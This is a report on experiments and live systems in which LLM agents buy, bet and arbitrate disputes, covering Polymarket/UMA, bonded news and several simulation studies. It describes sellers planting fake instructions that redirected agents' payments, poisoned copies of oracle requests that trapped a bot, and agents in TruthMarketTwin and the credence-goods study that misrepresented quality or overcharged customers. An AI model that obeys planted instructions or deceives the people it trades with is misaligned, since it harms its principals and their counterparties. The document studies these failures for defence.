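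An author who posts a bond has probably agreed to a contract, so an automated ruling could be lawful if the author can ask for a person to step in. It is unclear whether losing a $400 bond counts as a significant effect, but losing one's savings would be a much stronger case. EU data-protection authorities said in guidance revised in 2018 that human involvement must be meaningful and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. A reviewer who routinely approves whatever the panel decided is unlikely to meet that standard.

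## Market experiments with agents that buy and bet

The judges in the accuracy tests lost nothing when they were wrong. In a market experiment, researchers give agents a budget, attach prices and penalties to their choices, and record what they do. The money is nearly always simulated.

Using simulated money limits some conclusions more than others. A model receives information about its money only as text, and that text can be the same whether a $1,000 balance is real or invented. Simulated money can therefore show how a model responds to particular prices and penalties. The researchers also know which sellers lied, because they can see every agent's choices. But simulated money can't show them how people would respond to real losses. An owner might switch off an agent that loses money, and a dishonest seller would keep looking for tricks that work.

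### Reading before paying

Information is hard to sell because a buyer can't tell what a report about the bridge is worth without reading it, and after reading it has no need to pay. Kenneth Arrow described this problem, which economists now call the buyer's inspection paradox.

A software agent offers a way around the paradox because its operator can make it forget what it has read. *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) describes the Information Bazaar, a simulated market built on this idea. A buyer's agent posts a question and a maximum budget. Sellers' agents search their own documents and reply with quotes, each containing a full passage and its price. The buyer's agent shortlists three quotes, reads the passages and decides which to buy. The market then deletes the passages it didn't buy from its memory, so the buyer sees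 only what the agent bought. The agent can use its purchases to ask follow-up questions until it has a good answer or runs out of money.

The agents bought passages from 725 research papers about language models, at an average price of about $10. They ran on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, all long out of date, so the results are mainly of historical interest. The researchers knew which passage best answered each question. GPT-4 bought that passage and no others 17% more often when it could read the passages before buying than when it saw only titles. The gain was 18% for Llama 2 and 5% for GPT-3.5. GPT-4, acting as evaluator, also rated the answers higher for the same spending when agents could read first. When they couldn't, answers stopped improving once an agent had spent about $50.

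The models were less sensible about price. Rahaman and colleagues raised the price of the best passage from $0 to $80 while two alternatives stayed at $10. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sensibly switched to the alternatives as the price rose. Llama 2 preferred the best passage at a moderate price and avoided it when it was very cheap, perhaps because it took a low price as a sign of poor quality. When two passages said the same thing in different words, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 sometimes bought both, or the more expensive one. GPT-3.5 made far fewer of these mistakes when it first wrote an argument between a character who wanted the best information and another who wanted to save money.

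Every passage came from a real paper, so the Bazaar tested whether agents could recognise relevant information, but not whether they could spot false information. The market also wipes an agent's memory of any article it turns down, so an agent that rejected an article because it looked false could not then name the false proposition, which it must do to challenge it. If it filed the challenge before the wipe, it would reveal part of an article that nobody has paid for.

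### What the seller leaves out

*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) points out that a buyer who reads the information for sale is still not on equal terms with the seller. Suppose a buyer thinks an event has a 10% chance of happening, and a seller knows two relevant facts. The first fact alone would raise the buyer's estimate to 40%, but both together would raise it only to 20%. By the paper's definition of value, the first fact looks worth about seven times as much to the buyer as the pair. A seller who earns more when the information looks more valuable will withhold the second fact. In the bridge example, the first fact might be that the council held a vote on closing the bridge, and the second that the vote was only to commission a study.

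Their remedy lets the inspecting agent go back to the market before it decides and ask for information about the offer it is inspecting. This gives rival sellers a reason to supply the missing fact. A second agent inspects those new offers and can consult the market in turn, down to a fixed depth.

The agents have to remember the information they buy at every level. In one of the paper's examples, a person choosing dinner can buy the facts that raw legumes are toxic and that rice is unhealthy. While deciding whether to buy the first fact, the agent learns that boiling removes the toxins. If it uses this only to decide on that purchase and then forgets it, the person eats rice, although boiled legumes would have been better.

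Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that a buyer that doesn't yet know what the offers will be can expect to do at least as well under this protocol as under any other that uses only information the buyer has paid for. The proof assumes that the buyer updates its beliefs perfectly, which LLMs don't do. They also provide a working server, but their support for the protocol comes from the proof rather than from a trial with LLM buyers.

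The same paper describes a related scheme for rewarding AI models during training, along with a weakness in that scheme. If a misleading objection to a true claim is cheap and answering it costs $100, nobody will make the claim unless being right is worth that much to them. With bonded news, an honest author with a small story might stay silent for the same reason.

### Taking the first offer

Buyers in the Bazaar compared their final options side by side, but in many markets offers arrive one at a time. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft project, simulated markets with 100 customers and 300 businesses, with agents acting for both. The customers wanted a Mexican meal or a contractor. Each customer's agent searched for businesses, exchanged messages with them, received proposals and paid for one. A purchase had value only if it met all the customer's requirements,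 and the agent's task was to find the cheapest one that did.

When the researchers gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. But when the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, the total benefit to restaurant customers fell by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

The agents strongly favoured the business that replied first, choosing its proposal 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and market, and rarely choosing the third. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for speed, but the smallest advantage, when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, was 4.5-fold (60% against 13%). The judges in the prompt experiments showed order effects after reading both answers, whereas some of these agents paid before seeing a second proposal.

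Bansal and colleagues suspect that the agents' habit of taking the first offer helps explain why more search results led to worse purchases, since an agent that contacts more unsuitable businesses is more likely to hear from one of them first. The habit does no harm if later offers are no better, but in a market for news it would favor whoever publishes first over those who take time to check a story. An operator could prevent the agent from paying until it has received several offers, which seems a simple precaution.

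The researchers also let some businesses try to manipulate customers' agents with invented credentials and reviews, warnings about rivals, and text disguised as instructions to the agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted, although the strongest fake instructions had some effect on Gemini. GPT-4o and two small open-weight models were much easier to manipulate, and fake instructions often redirected all of their payments. Sonnet 4.5 still took the first proposal every time in some tests, so an agent that resists manipulation evidently won't always wait for other offers.

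These models are at least about a year old, and newer ones may do better. But the researchers wrote the manipulative text in advance, and the businesses, unlike real sellers, didn't learn from their sales.

### Reputation and warrants

If a seller fools a buyer's agent, the market may still be able to punish the seller. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of doing so in a simulation called TruthMarketTwin. GPT-4o agents played buyers and sellers. Each seller chose the real quality of its goods and the quality it advertised, while the platform fixed the prices. Buyers learned the real quality after paying and gave each seller a thumbs up or down.

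In half of the markets, a seller could also attach a warrant, a bond on the advertised quality. An honest sale of a high-quality item earned the seller $4, and selling a low-quality item as high-quality earned $6. The deceived buyer lost $4. If the item had a warrant, the buyer could pay $1 to challenge and collect the seller's $8 bond, so the seller lost $2 overall and the buyer gained $3. With these payoffs, lying about a warranted item is less profitable than honesty if buyers challenge more than a quarter of such lies.

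| Average of five runs | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresented sales | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| All sales | 357.0 | 461.6 |
| Share misrepresented | 12.8% | 3.0% |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total benefit | $776 | $1,485 |

Warrants clearly helped in this simulation, but a challenge succeeded exactly when the seller had lied, so the experiment shows what warrants achieve with a perfect arbiter. Warrants were also optional. A seller who lied without one risked only bad ratings, so the scheme depends on buyers preferring goods with warrants.

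When the researchers asked sellers in the ratings-only markets about their plans, every seller said it intended to exploit the final round, when a bad rating no longer matters. The questions may have prompted that answer. Low-quality goods were most common in the first round, before any ratings were visible, at about 48 items, and then settled at 10 to 13 a round.

Lei and colleagues then sent sellers messages about rising fees, a price war or a debt crisis. With warrants, misrepresented sales averaged 0 under the fee message and 1 under the debt message. Under the price-war message, they averaged 8.0, close to the 9.8 with ratings alone. Lei and colleagues explain that a price war squeezes the profit from honest sales, but the platform still fixed the prices, so that profit didn't actually shrink. The sellers seem to have responded to the message rather than to their actual payoffs, which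 suggests that a well-chosen message could weaken the effect of a stake.

The ratings-only markets had 7.4 to 9.8 misrepresented sales under these three messages, fewer than the 14.0 with warrants in the main experiment. Sellers could communicate with one another in these runs but not in the main experiment. So the amount of lying under a reputation system depends heavily on other features of the market, and the drop from 45.8 to 14.0 is a poor guide to the effect of warrants in other markets.

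### When buyers can't judge quality

Buyers in TruthMarketTwin learned exactly what they had bought, but buyers of what economists call credence goods often can't judge their purchase even afterwards. Someone who pays a mechanic often can't tell whether the car needed all that work, and someone who buys a report of a private meeting may never learn whether it was accurate.

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) used GPT-5.1 to simulate a market in which four experts competed for four customers. Each customer had a big or a small problem with equal probability, and only the experts could tell which. A cheap treatment cost the expert $2 and fixed only small problems, while an expensive one cost $6 and fixed both. A customer who bought treatment gained $10 if it worked, minus the price. A customer who stayed out of the market earned $1.60.

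The researchers varied the rules and the goal they gave the experts. The table shows how many customers hired an expert when the market ran only once.

| Goal given to the experts | No rules | Must charge for the treatment actually given | Must solve the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | All | All |
| Maximise own payoff | None | None | All |
| Care only about fairness | None | None | All |
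| Maximise joint payoff | Almost all | All | All |

With no rules, experts given no goal or a selfish one always intended to provide the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one. Experts told to care about fairness or the joint payoff were mostly honest. Requiring experts to solve the customer's problem brought every customer into the market. Experts with no goal or a selfish one still overcharged when they could, but this only moved money from customers to experts.

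Customers focused more on prices than on the incentives those prices gave the expert. Under the second rule, they hired experts with no assigned goal at average prices of $4 for the cheap treatment and $7 for the expensive one. Those experts made $2 on the cheap treatment and $1 on the expensive one, so they had a reason to give everyone the cheap one. A customer who worked this out would expect to gain $1 by hiring one of them, less than by not hiring anyone.

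When the same agents played 16 rounds, competition lowered prices and most customers entered the market, but experts with no assigned goal or a selfish one kept cheating. Letting customers recognise experts from earlier rounds raised the customers' total income from $103 to $184 when there were no rules and experts had no assigned goal. When experts were selfish, it lowered that income from $160 to $55, below the $102 customers would have made by never hiring anyone.

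The rule that experts must solve the problem resembles a bond with an arbiter that never errs, but the simulation enforces it by removing the option to break it. In a real market, someone has to detect the failure first. Assigning goals is easier, since one sentence in the prompt stopped most of the cheating. However, an operator can write that sentence only for its own agent, and a customer usually can't see what goal the seller gave its agent.

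### Whether a stake changes the answers

These experiments changed prices, rules and goals, but none tested whether a judge reads more carefully when it has something to lose. Two other studies come closer to testing this.

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, tested the popular belief that models do better work if the user offers a tip or makes a threat. On difficult academic benchmarks, neither had a meaningful effect overall. Performance on some individual questions changed a lot, with improvements of up to 36% according to Search Engine Journal, but the researchers found no reliable way to predict which ones. That pattern looks more like the effect of rewording a prompt than of extra effort. The study did not test a balance that goes down after each mistake.

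In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, Todasco (2025) had three models predict whether six other models had answered each of 100 maths and logic questions correctly. In the control runs, they answered only yes or no. In the betting runs, they started with a million invented coins and also bet between 1 and 100,000 coins on each prediction, at even odds. In both kinds of run, the models saw their results after each of the first three rounds of 25 questions.

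Accuracy was 81.5% in the betting runs and 79.1% in the control runs. With nine runs of each kind, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 9% of the time. Over the four rounds, accuracy rose from 75.3% to 87.2% in the betting runs and from 79.4% to 82.3% in the control runs.

The bettors' extra accuracy may have come largely from learning sooner which models were weak, and they probably weren't examining the questions more closely. Four of the six models they were predicting were right at least 90% of the time, and the other two were right 22% and 38% of the time. Someone who always predicted success for the first four and failure for the other two would have scored 86.2% without reading a question. The bettors came closer to this rule than the control group did. They predicted success for the two weak models about 30% of the time, compared with 48% in the control runs.

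The size of the bets is more interesting.

| Coins bet | Number of bets | Predictions that were right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001 to 40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| More than 40,000 | 170 | 98.8% |

Todasco concludes that betting reveals how confident a model is. Part of the link between bet size and accuracy has a simpler explanation, because the models could bet more as they won coins. With 150 bets a round, the average bet could be at most about 6,700 coins in the first round but about 29,000 in the last, when accuracy was also higher. Even so, 168 of the 170 largest bets were right, a better rate than in any round as a whole, so bet size probably did partly reflect confidence. The control runs didn't ask the models for a probability, so we can't tell whether betting reveals more than asking directly would.

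The models also didn't clearly profit from varying their bets. They finished with 6.7 million coins on average, but would have had about 7.0 million if they had spread all their coins evenly over the same predictions in every round. In three of the nine betting runs, a model slightly overspent its balance, so ordinary software should enforce the spending limit on a real wallet.

### Stakes that select agents

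A stake can make a market more accurate without changing any agent's answers, because agents that are often wrong run out of money. Suppose half of the disputers on Polymarket are right 80% of the time and half are right 60% of the time. On the earlier terms, the more accurate agents gain $150 per dispute on average and the less accurate ones lose $75. A less accurate agent that starts with $3,000 would lose it over about 40 disputes. As these agents leave, the average accuracy of the rest rises from 70% to 80%.

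This kind of selection is slow, and it delays honest proposers, because each weak agent files about 16 mistaken disputes before its money runs out. It can also reward luck. If 1,000 agents each guess on ten even-odds bets, about one of them will win all ten. The owner of a losing agent can refill its wallet or relaunch the same model under a new address. If every agent runs on the same model, there may be no better judge to select.

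None of these experiments shows selection, in which agents that lose money drop out. Todasco's bettors never lost coins, and Lei and colleagues reset every agent's budget after each round. Erlei and Meub's results suggest that selection could even favour the wrong agents. In their repeated market with no rules, the experts told to maximise the joint payoff served customers best but lost about $60 as a group over 16 rounds, while the selfish experts made a profit by cheating. With real money, the honest experts would have gone out of business first.

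## What systems in use have shown

In a live system, people lose real money when a ruling goes against them, and some try to influence the ruling. The simulations lacked both conditions. But nobody has a list of the correct rulings for a live system, so an observer can usually see only who challenged what and who won. Most of the evidence also concerns human arbiters, or software that works alongside them, because few systems let a model rule when real money is at stake.

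### Who votes on Polymarket's disputes

UMA's token holders can vote on disputes over their own Polymarket bets. In 2026, The Wall Street Journal used blockchain data to match UMA's voters to Polymarket accounts. It linked at least 60% of the voters active over the previous year directly to an account. In more than 300 disputes, nearly one in five, at least one voter had money at stake. The ten largest wallets held more than half of the votes in most disputes.

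The first two figures are minimums, because a voter can also bet from an account that nobody has connected to them. They don't show that anyone voted dishonestly, or that a voter with a bet changed a result. Better evidence would come from checking whether voters with a bet vote for the outcome they bet on more often than other voters in the same dispute do.

A spokesman for Risk Labs, the foundation that oversees UMA, told the Journal that it had never seen credible evidence of manipulation, and that the complaints came from a small number of traders who had lost money. Polymarket added that only 0.2% of its contracts lead to a vote. (Dow Jones, which publishes the Journal, has a data partnership with Polymarket.)

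UMA fines voters who end up in the minority, but the fine is small compared with what a bet can be worth. Suppose a voter has staked $100,000 in tokens, would gain $20,000 on a bet if the ruling is No, and expects the majority to vote Yes. The fine for voting No would be about $100, so doing it is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a No ruling by more than half a percentage point. A wallet with several percent of the votes could easily do that. The voter's tokens would also lose value if people stopped trusting UMA, but their price would have to fall by about a fifth after a single bad ruling to cancel the gain.

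One voter, who goes by "Scout", told the Journal that he routinely bet on the disputes he voted on. UMA.rocks, a service that votes on behalf of other token holders, had dropped him from its voting committee over alleged market manipulation, which he denies. He argued that betting made his votes better, since voters with nothing at stake spent "five minutes max" on research. A bet does give a voter a reason to do more research, but someone who bets first is paid only if one particular answer wins, so they will probably look for arguments that support it.

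A large holder can also influence voters who have no bet. According to Gensyn's *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles*, UMA ruled in 2025 that Ukraine had signed a minerals deal with the US, with no evidence that a deal existed, because one holder controlled more than 25% of the tokens. Schuh (2026) also says in *Accord* that a voter with about 25% changed the outcome of a $7 million market that March. Both sources promote other ways of settling disputes. UMA now requires 65% of the votes, so if that rule applied then, other voters must have sided with the large holder. The fine gives them a reason to, because anyone who expects a large holder to win is safest voting the same way.

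Vigna (2026) reports in *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* on a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's way of establishing the truth can be manipulated.

Replacing these voters with an LLM judge could remove their conflicts of interest, and the judge could read for longer than five minutes at little cost.

### What a model could have settled about the suit

Replacing the voters would have done less to resolve the dispute over Zelenskyy's suit. Gensyn reports that the oracle first settled on Yes after news outlets showed him in formal clothes. Token holders then changed the result to No, arguing that an earlier ruling had found that a similar outfit was not a suit.

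An LLM judge could have established when the photographs were taken, what he was wearing and which newspapers called it a suit. But both sides could accept all of that and still disagree about what counts as a suit. If the rules had defined a suit as an outfit that at least six of ten named newspapers call one, a model could have counted the articles and given a ruling that anyone could check. Without such a rule, the model has to choose a definition itself, and the prompt experiments suggest that small changes in wording matter most on borderline questions like this one.

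A judge given only the rules and the news wouldn't have had access to the earlier ruling. The operator could include past rulings in the prompt, but would then have to decide whether they bind the judge. Traders would also need to see those rulings before betting.

The judge could also have answered "50-50", which pays 50 cents for each token on either side, so traders still gain or lose money depending on what they paid. Someone who paid 20 cents for a Yes token gains 30 cents, and someone who paid 80 cents for a No token loses 30. Refunding what each person paid would be fairer, but the contract would have to track who paid what, because tokens change hands many times before a market closes.

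A pinned model would have let traders test it on pictures of different outfits in May, to see how it applied the word before they bet.

Other recent disputes were about wording. In June 2026, a $345 million market on peace with Iran stalled over whether an interim agreement met the contract's requirement of a "permanent" peace (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*). The Wall Street Journal describes a man who bet $567 that Israel and Hezbollah would not agree to a ceasefire. Israel then made a truce with the Lebanese government, and voters decided, with 87% of the votes, that it covered Hezbollah. The man, who had read the rules carefully, lost his bet and still thinks the ruling was wrong.

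These cases attract the most attention, but most disputes are about proposals made too early. A model that only checked whether an event was over could therefore resolve many disputes and leave those about wording to people.

### Bots that risk money on answers

Polymarket Guide's *Landscape* lists bots among both the proposers and the disputers on Polymarket. UMA's Optimistic Truth Bot risked no money, so better evidence of what can happen to a bot with a wallet comes from one of UMA's users.

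In August 2026, the owner of a bot that proposes answers to UMA's oracle asked UMA's token holders for a refund, in *Request to refund 37,875 USDC.e burned by self-disputing 86 poisoned requests*. (USDC.e is a digital token worth about a dollar.) Over about fifteen hours, somebody had posted 7,605 copies of real Polymarket questions to the oracle. Each copy had the original's wording and rules, plus one extra address at the end. The bot answered 88 of them and locked up $55,250.

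The copies that caught the bot offered no reward and had a dispute window of a billion seconds, or about 31.7 years. The bot's owner couldn't get the money back before 2058 unless somebody disputed the answers, so the owner disputed 86 of them, posting another $54,250 to do so. When a dispute ends, the loser forfeits the bond and a fee, and the winner collects half of that bond. The owner was on both sides, so a dispute with a $500 bond and a $250 fee took $750 per side and returned $1,000. In total, the owner got back $70,625, and $37,875 went to UMA's treasury.

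The owner then looked up the 86 real markets, and all had settled the way the bot had answered. The bot still lost nearly $38,000 because it was answering requests that Polymarket had never made. It had matched each request to a market by an identification number in the text, which whoever made the copies had copied too. The bot now works only from Polymarket's own list of questions.

This is one owner's account, though it links to transactions that anyone can check. The owner doesn't say whether the bot uses an LLM. The same trick could have fooled an LLM, since the text it would have read was genuine. Ordinary software should check where a request came from, how long its window is and what it pays before the agent locks up any money.

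UMA has tried to reduce bad proposals by letting only whitelisted addresses make them. According to UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025), an address qualifies if it has made at least five proposals in the past six months with at least 95% accuracy. By November 2025, the whitelist had grown to 177 addresses. In its first month, there were 59% fewer incorrect proposals and 68% fewer disputes than in August.

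The whitelist probably explains part of these large drops. But UMA compared one month with another, so changes in the number or type of markets could also have contributed. The drop in disputes also didn't last. Polymarket had more than 1,150 disputed bets in the first months of 2026, more than in all of 2025, although trading had also grown quickly.

The entry requirement can also let in inaccurate bots. An address with five proposals needs a perfect score, but a bot that is right 80% of the time has a 33% chance of getting all five right. Someone who runs ten such bots under different addresses can expect about three to qualify. Removing addresses that later fall below 95% helps, but only after they have made more mistakes.

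### Models as validators

GenLayer comes closer to letting models act as arbiters. It is a blockchain for contracts that depend on a judgement, such as whether somebody finished a job properly. According to GenLayer, validators, the computers that approve transactions, run different AI models and vote on the outcome. GenLayer's *Appeals Process* says that participants can post a bond and appeal before the result becomes final, and that new validators then join the original group to reassess the case.

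Appealing to new models helps only if they make different mistakes from the first ones. In Kota's test, Llama shared 77% of DeepSeek's mistakes, so it would have corrected only 23% of them on appeal, even if the losing side had appealed every one.

These pages are the operator's description of its rules, so they aren't evidence that the rulings are right. An outsider would also need to know how many cases the validators have settled, how many people appealed and how many appeals succeeded. Even then, if few appeals succeed, the original validators may be accurate, or the new validators who hear the appeals may be repeating their mistakes. To find out which, someone independent has to check a random sample of rulings, including those that nobody appealed.

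Polymarket may soon find it easier to try other arbiters. The Block's *Polymarket rolls out V2 upgrade with single ERC-1155 positions contract, pUSD collateral* (October 2026) reported that new markets would tentatively move to a system that can take answers from UMA, Chainlink and other sources. An AI arbiter could start with small markets while UMA's voters kept deciding the large ones, although the announcement includes no such plan.

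### A claim that its author refuted

AITRAP, the platform described in the first section, is already running, with LLM agents challenging one another's claims. Agents earn rewards by adding "nodes" to a shared tree of work on six problem areas. The platform taxes those rewards, refunds some of the tax when another agent builds on a node, and charges a fee for bridges between areas. Every node stays on a public record that nobody can edit. The record had 95,948 nodes when Lei and Lei took their snapshot.

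Only 79 of those nodes were bridges, and three agents had made 65 of them. With so few bridges, an agent could have changed the outcome of the claim that most bridges would stay attached to one family of work. Adding 61 bridges attached to that family would have raised its share from 9 of 79 to half, enough for the claim to hold, and some agents were adding tens of nodes an hour. The bridge fee would have made this expensive, but with enough money at stake, an agent might find it cheaper to add the bridges than to lose the claim.

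The platform's operator can also change the facts that a claim is about. AITRAP introduced new rewards on 21 October 2026, two hours before the author registered the final version of the claim. The number of bridges rose from 9 to 79 in the five days before the snapshot. Lei and Lei suspect that the new rewards broke the earlier pattern, but they treat this only as a hypothesis.

The paper argues that an author who refutes their own claim is more credible than one who reports a success, because the author loses something by refuting it. That seems right in general, but Lei Zhenbing, the paper's first author, had other interests. He founded AITRAP and is the person behind the agent that made the claim. He gave up a stake on his own platform and gained a published example of the platform working well. The paper discloses this, and its data and script are deposited so that others can repeat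 the count.

The case shows that agents can turn a vague claim into a test that a program can run, and that an author can then accept a loss without a judge. At least three other claims in the same period ended through challenges by opponents instead. One case out of four is compatible with a true share from about 1% to 81%, so we can't tell how often authors refute their own claims. Lei and Lei predict that they will do so less often when more money is at stake. Other researchers could check this prediction against the public record.

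The case also provides little evidence about LLM judges, because a script resolved it by counting, and counting can't determine whether a news report is misleading.

### Sixteen transactions on Truth Post

Truth Post, the bonded news service, has even less of a record. Between its launch in 2023 and 9 April 2026, its contract recorded 16 transactions from outside. Tunçer lists five new articles, three bond increases, six steps in withdrawing bonds and two administrative changes, but no visible challenges.

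Tunçer doesn't blame the failed launch on any one cause. The launch left out both the system for scoring relevance and the budgets for paying participants, and it relied on a single fragile website. Other explanations are just as plausible. An honest author whose article nobody challenges gets only the bond back, so few people had a reason to post. With hardly any articles, readers had no reason to visit and challengers had nothing to find. Any of these causes would have left the record nearly empty, so we can't tell from it which explanation is right.

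The lack of challenges is equally uninformative. Even if a fifth of the articles people might post were false, there would be a 33% chance that all five posted articles were true. One of the five could also have been false and gone unchallenged because nobody read it closely.

LLM agents could help with part of this problem, since they can check every new article cheaply. But they would have had only five to check, and a service like this also needs authors and readers, which cheap checking doesn't provide.

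### Errors that nobody challenges

Polymarket has far more answers than anyone could check by hand. If nobody disputes a wrong answer, it becomes what UMA calls "accepted truth onchain" and isn't recorded as an error.

This makes the error rate impossible to work out from disputes alone. Let x be the share of all answers that challengers catch as wrong, and d the share of wrong answers that they catch. Then

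share of answers that are wrong = x / d

Stocktwits' *UMA's Truth Bot Joins Polymarket, Accuracy Hits 95%* repeats UMA's figure that only about 0.4% of proposals face genuine disputes. If all of those were wrong, challengers would catch 40 errors in 10,000 proposals. The table shows how many errors they would then miss for different values of d.

| Share of wrong answers that challengers catch | Errors caught | Errors missed | Answers that are wrong |
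|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40 | 2 | 0.42% |
| 50% | 40 | 40 | 0.80% |
| 10% | 40 | 360 | 4.00% |

The cases in all three rows would produce the same public record. A fall in disputes, like the one after UMA introduced its whitelist, could mean that proposers make fewer mistakes or that fewer people are checking. The number of disputes can also overstate disagreement, since the bot owner's 86 disputes involved no disagreement about the answer.

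On Polymarket, d is probably high in large markets, because someone about to lose a lot of money has a strong reason to object. With a $500 bond and a $250 fee, as in the bot owner's case, a disputer risks $750 to win $250. For a trader who thinks a dispute has a 60% chance of success, disputing is worth $2,850 on average if they also have $5,000 riding on the result, but it loses $138 on average if they have only $20 riding on it. A small trader may well accept an answer they think is wrong. A false article usually has no trader on the losing side, so Polymarket's low dispute rate is weak evidence about how a service like Truth Post would do, even with the same bonds and arbiter.

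The record also doesn't show which rulings were wrong. When UMA's voters get a dispute wrong, their answer still becomes the official one, and the proposer who was right loses the bond. If UMA's whitelist scores proposals by whether they match the final answer, that proposer's accuracy score also drops, while a proposer whose mistakes go unnoticed keeps a perfect score. Polymarket has overruled UMA on rare occasions, which gives outsiders a few cases to study, but Polymarket could be wrong too.

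The simplest remedy is to check a random sample of undisputed answers. If 1% of them are wrong, a sample of 299 has a 95% chance of including at least one error. The expert in Bosse and colleagues' study needed 13 minutes per question, so checking the sample at that rate would take about 65 hours. A site that handles billions of dollars could afford to pay for that work every month.

Another option is to have two teams check the same answers separately, and use the overlap to estimate what both missed. If one team finds a errors, the other finds b, and m of them are the same, then

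total errors ≈ a × b / m

Biologists use this formula to estimate how many fish are in a lake. If the teams find 30 and 20 errors, with 12 in common, the estimate is 50 in total. Together they have found 38, so about 12 remain.

The formula assumes that the two teams find errors independently. Two LLM agents tend to notice and miss the same things, which makes the overlap too large. If both agents found the same 18 errors, the estimate would drop to about 33, of which they would already have found 32. The operator would conclude that almost no errors were left, when both agents may have missed the same ones. At least one of the two teams should therefore be human.
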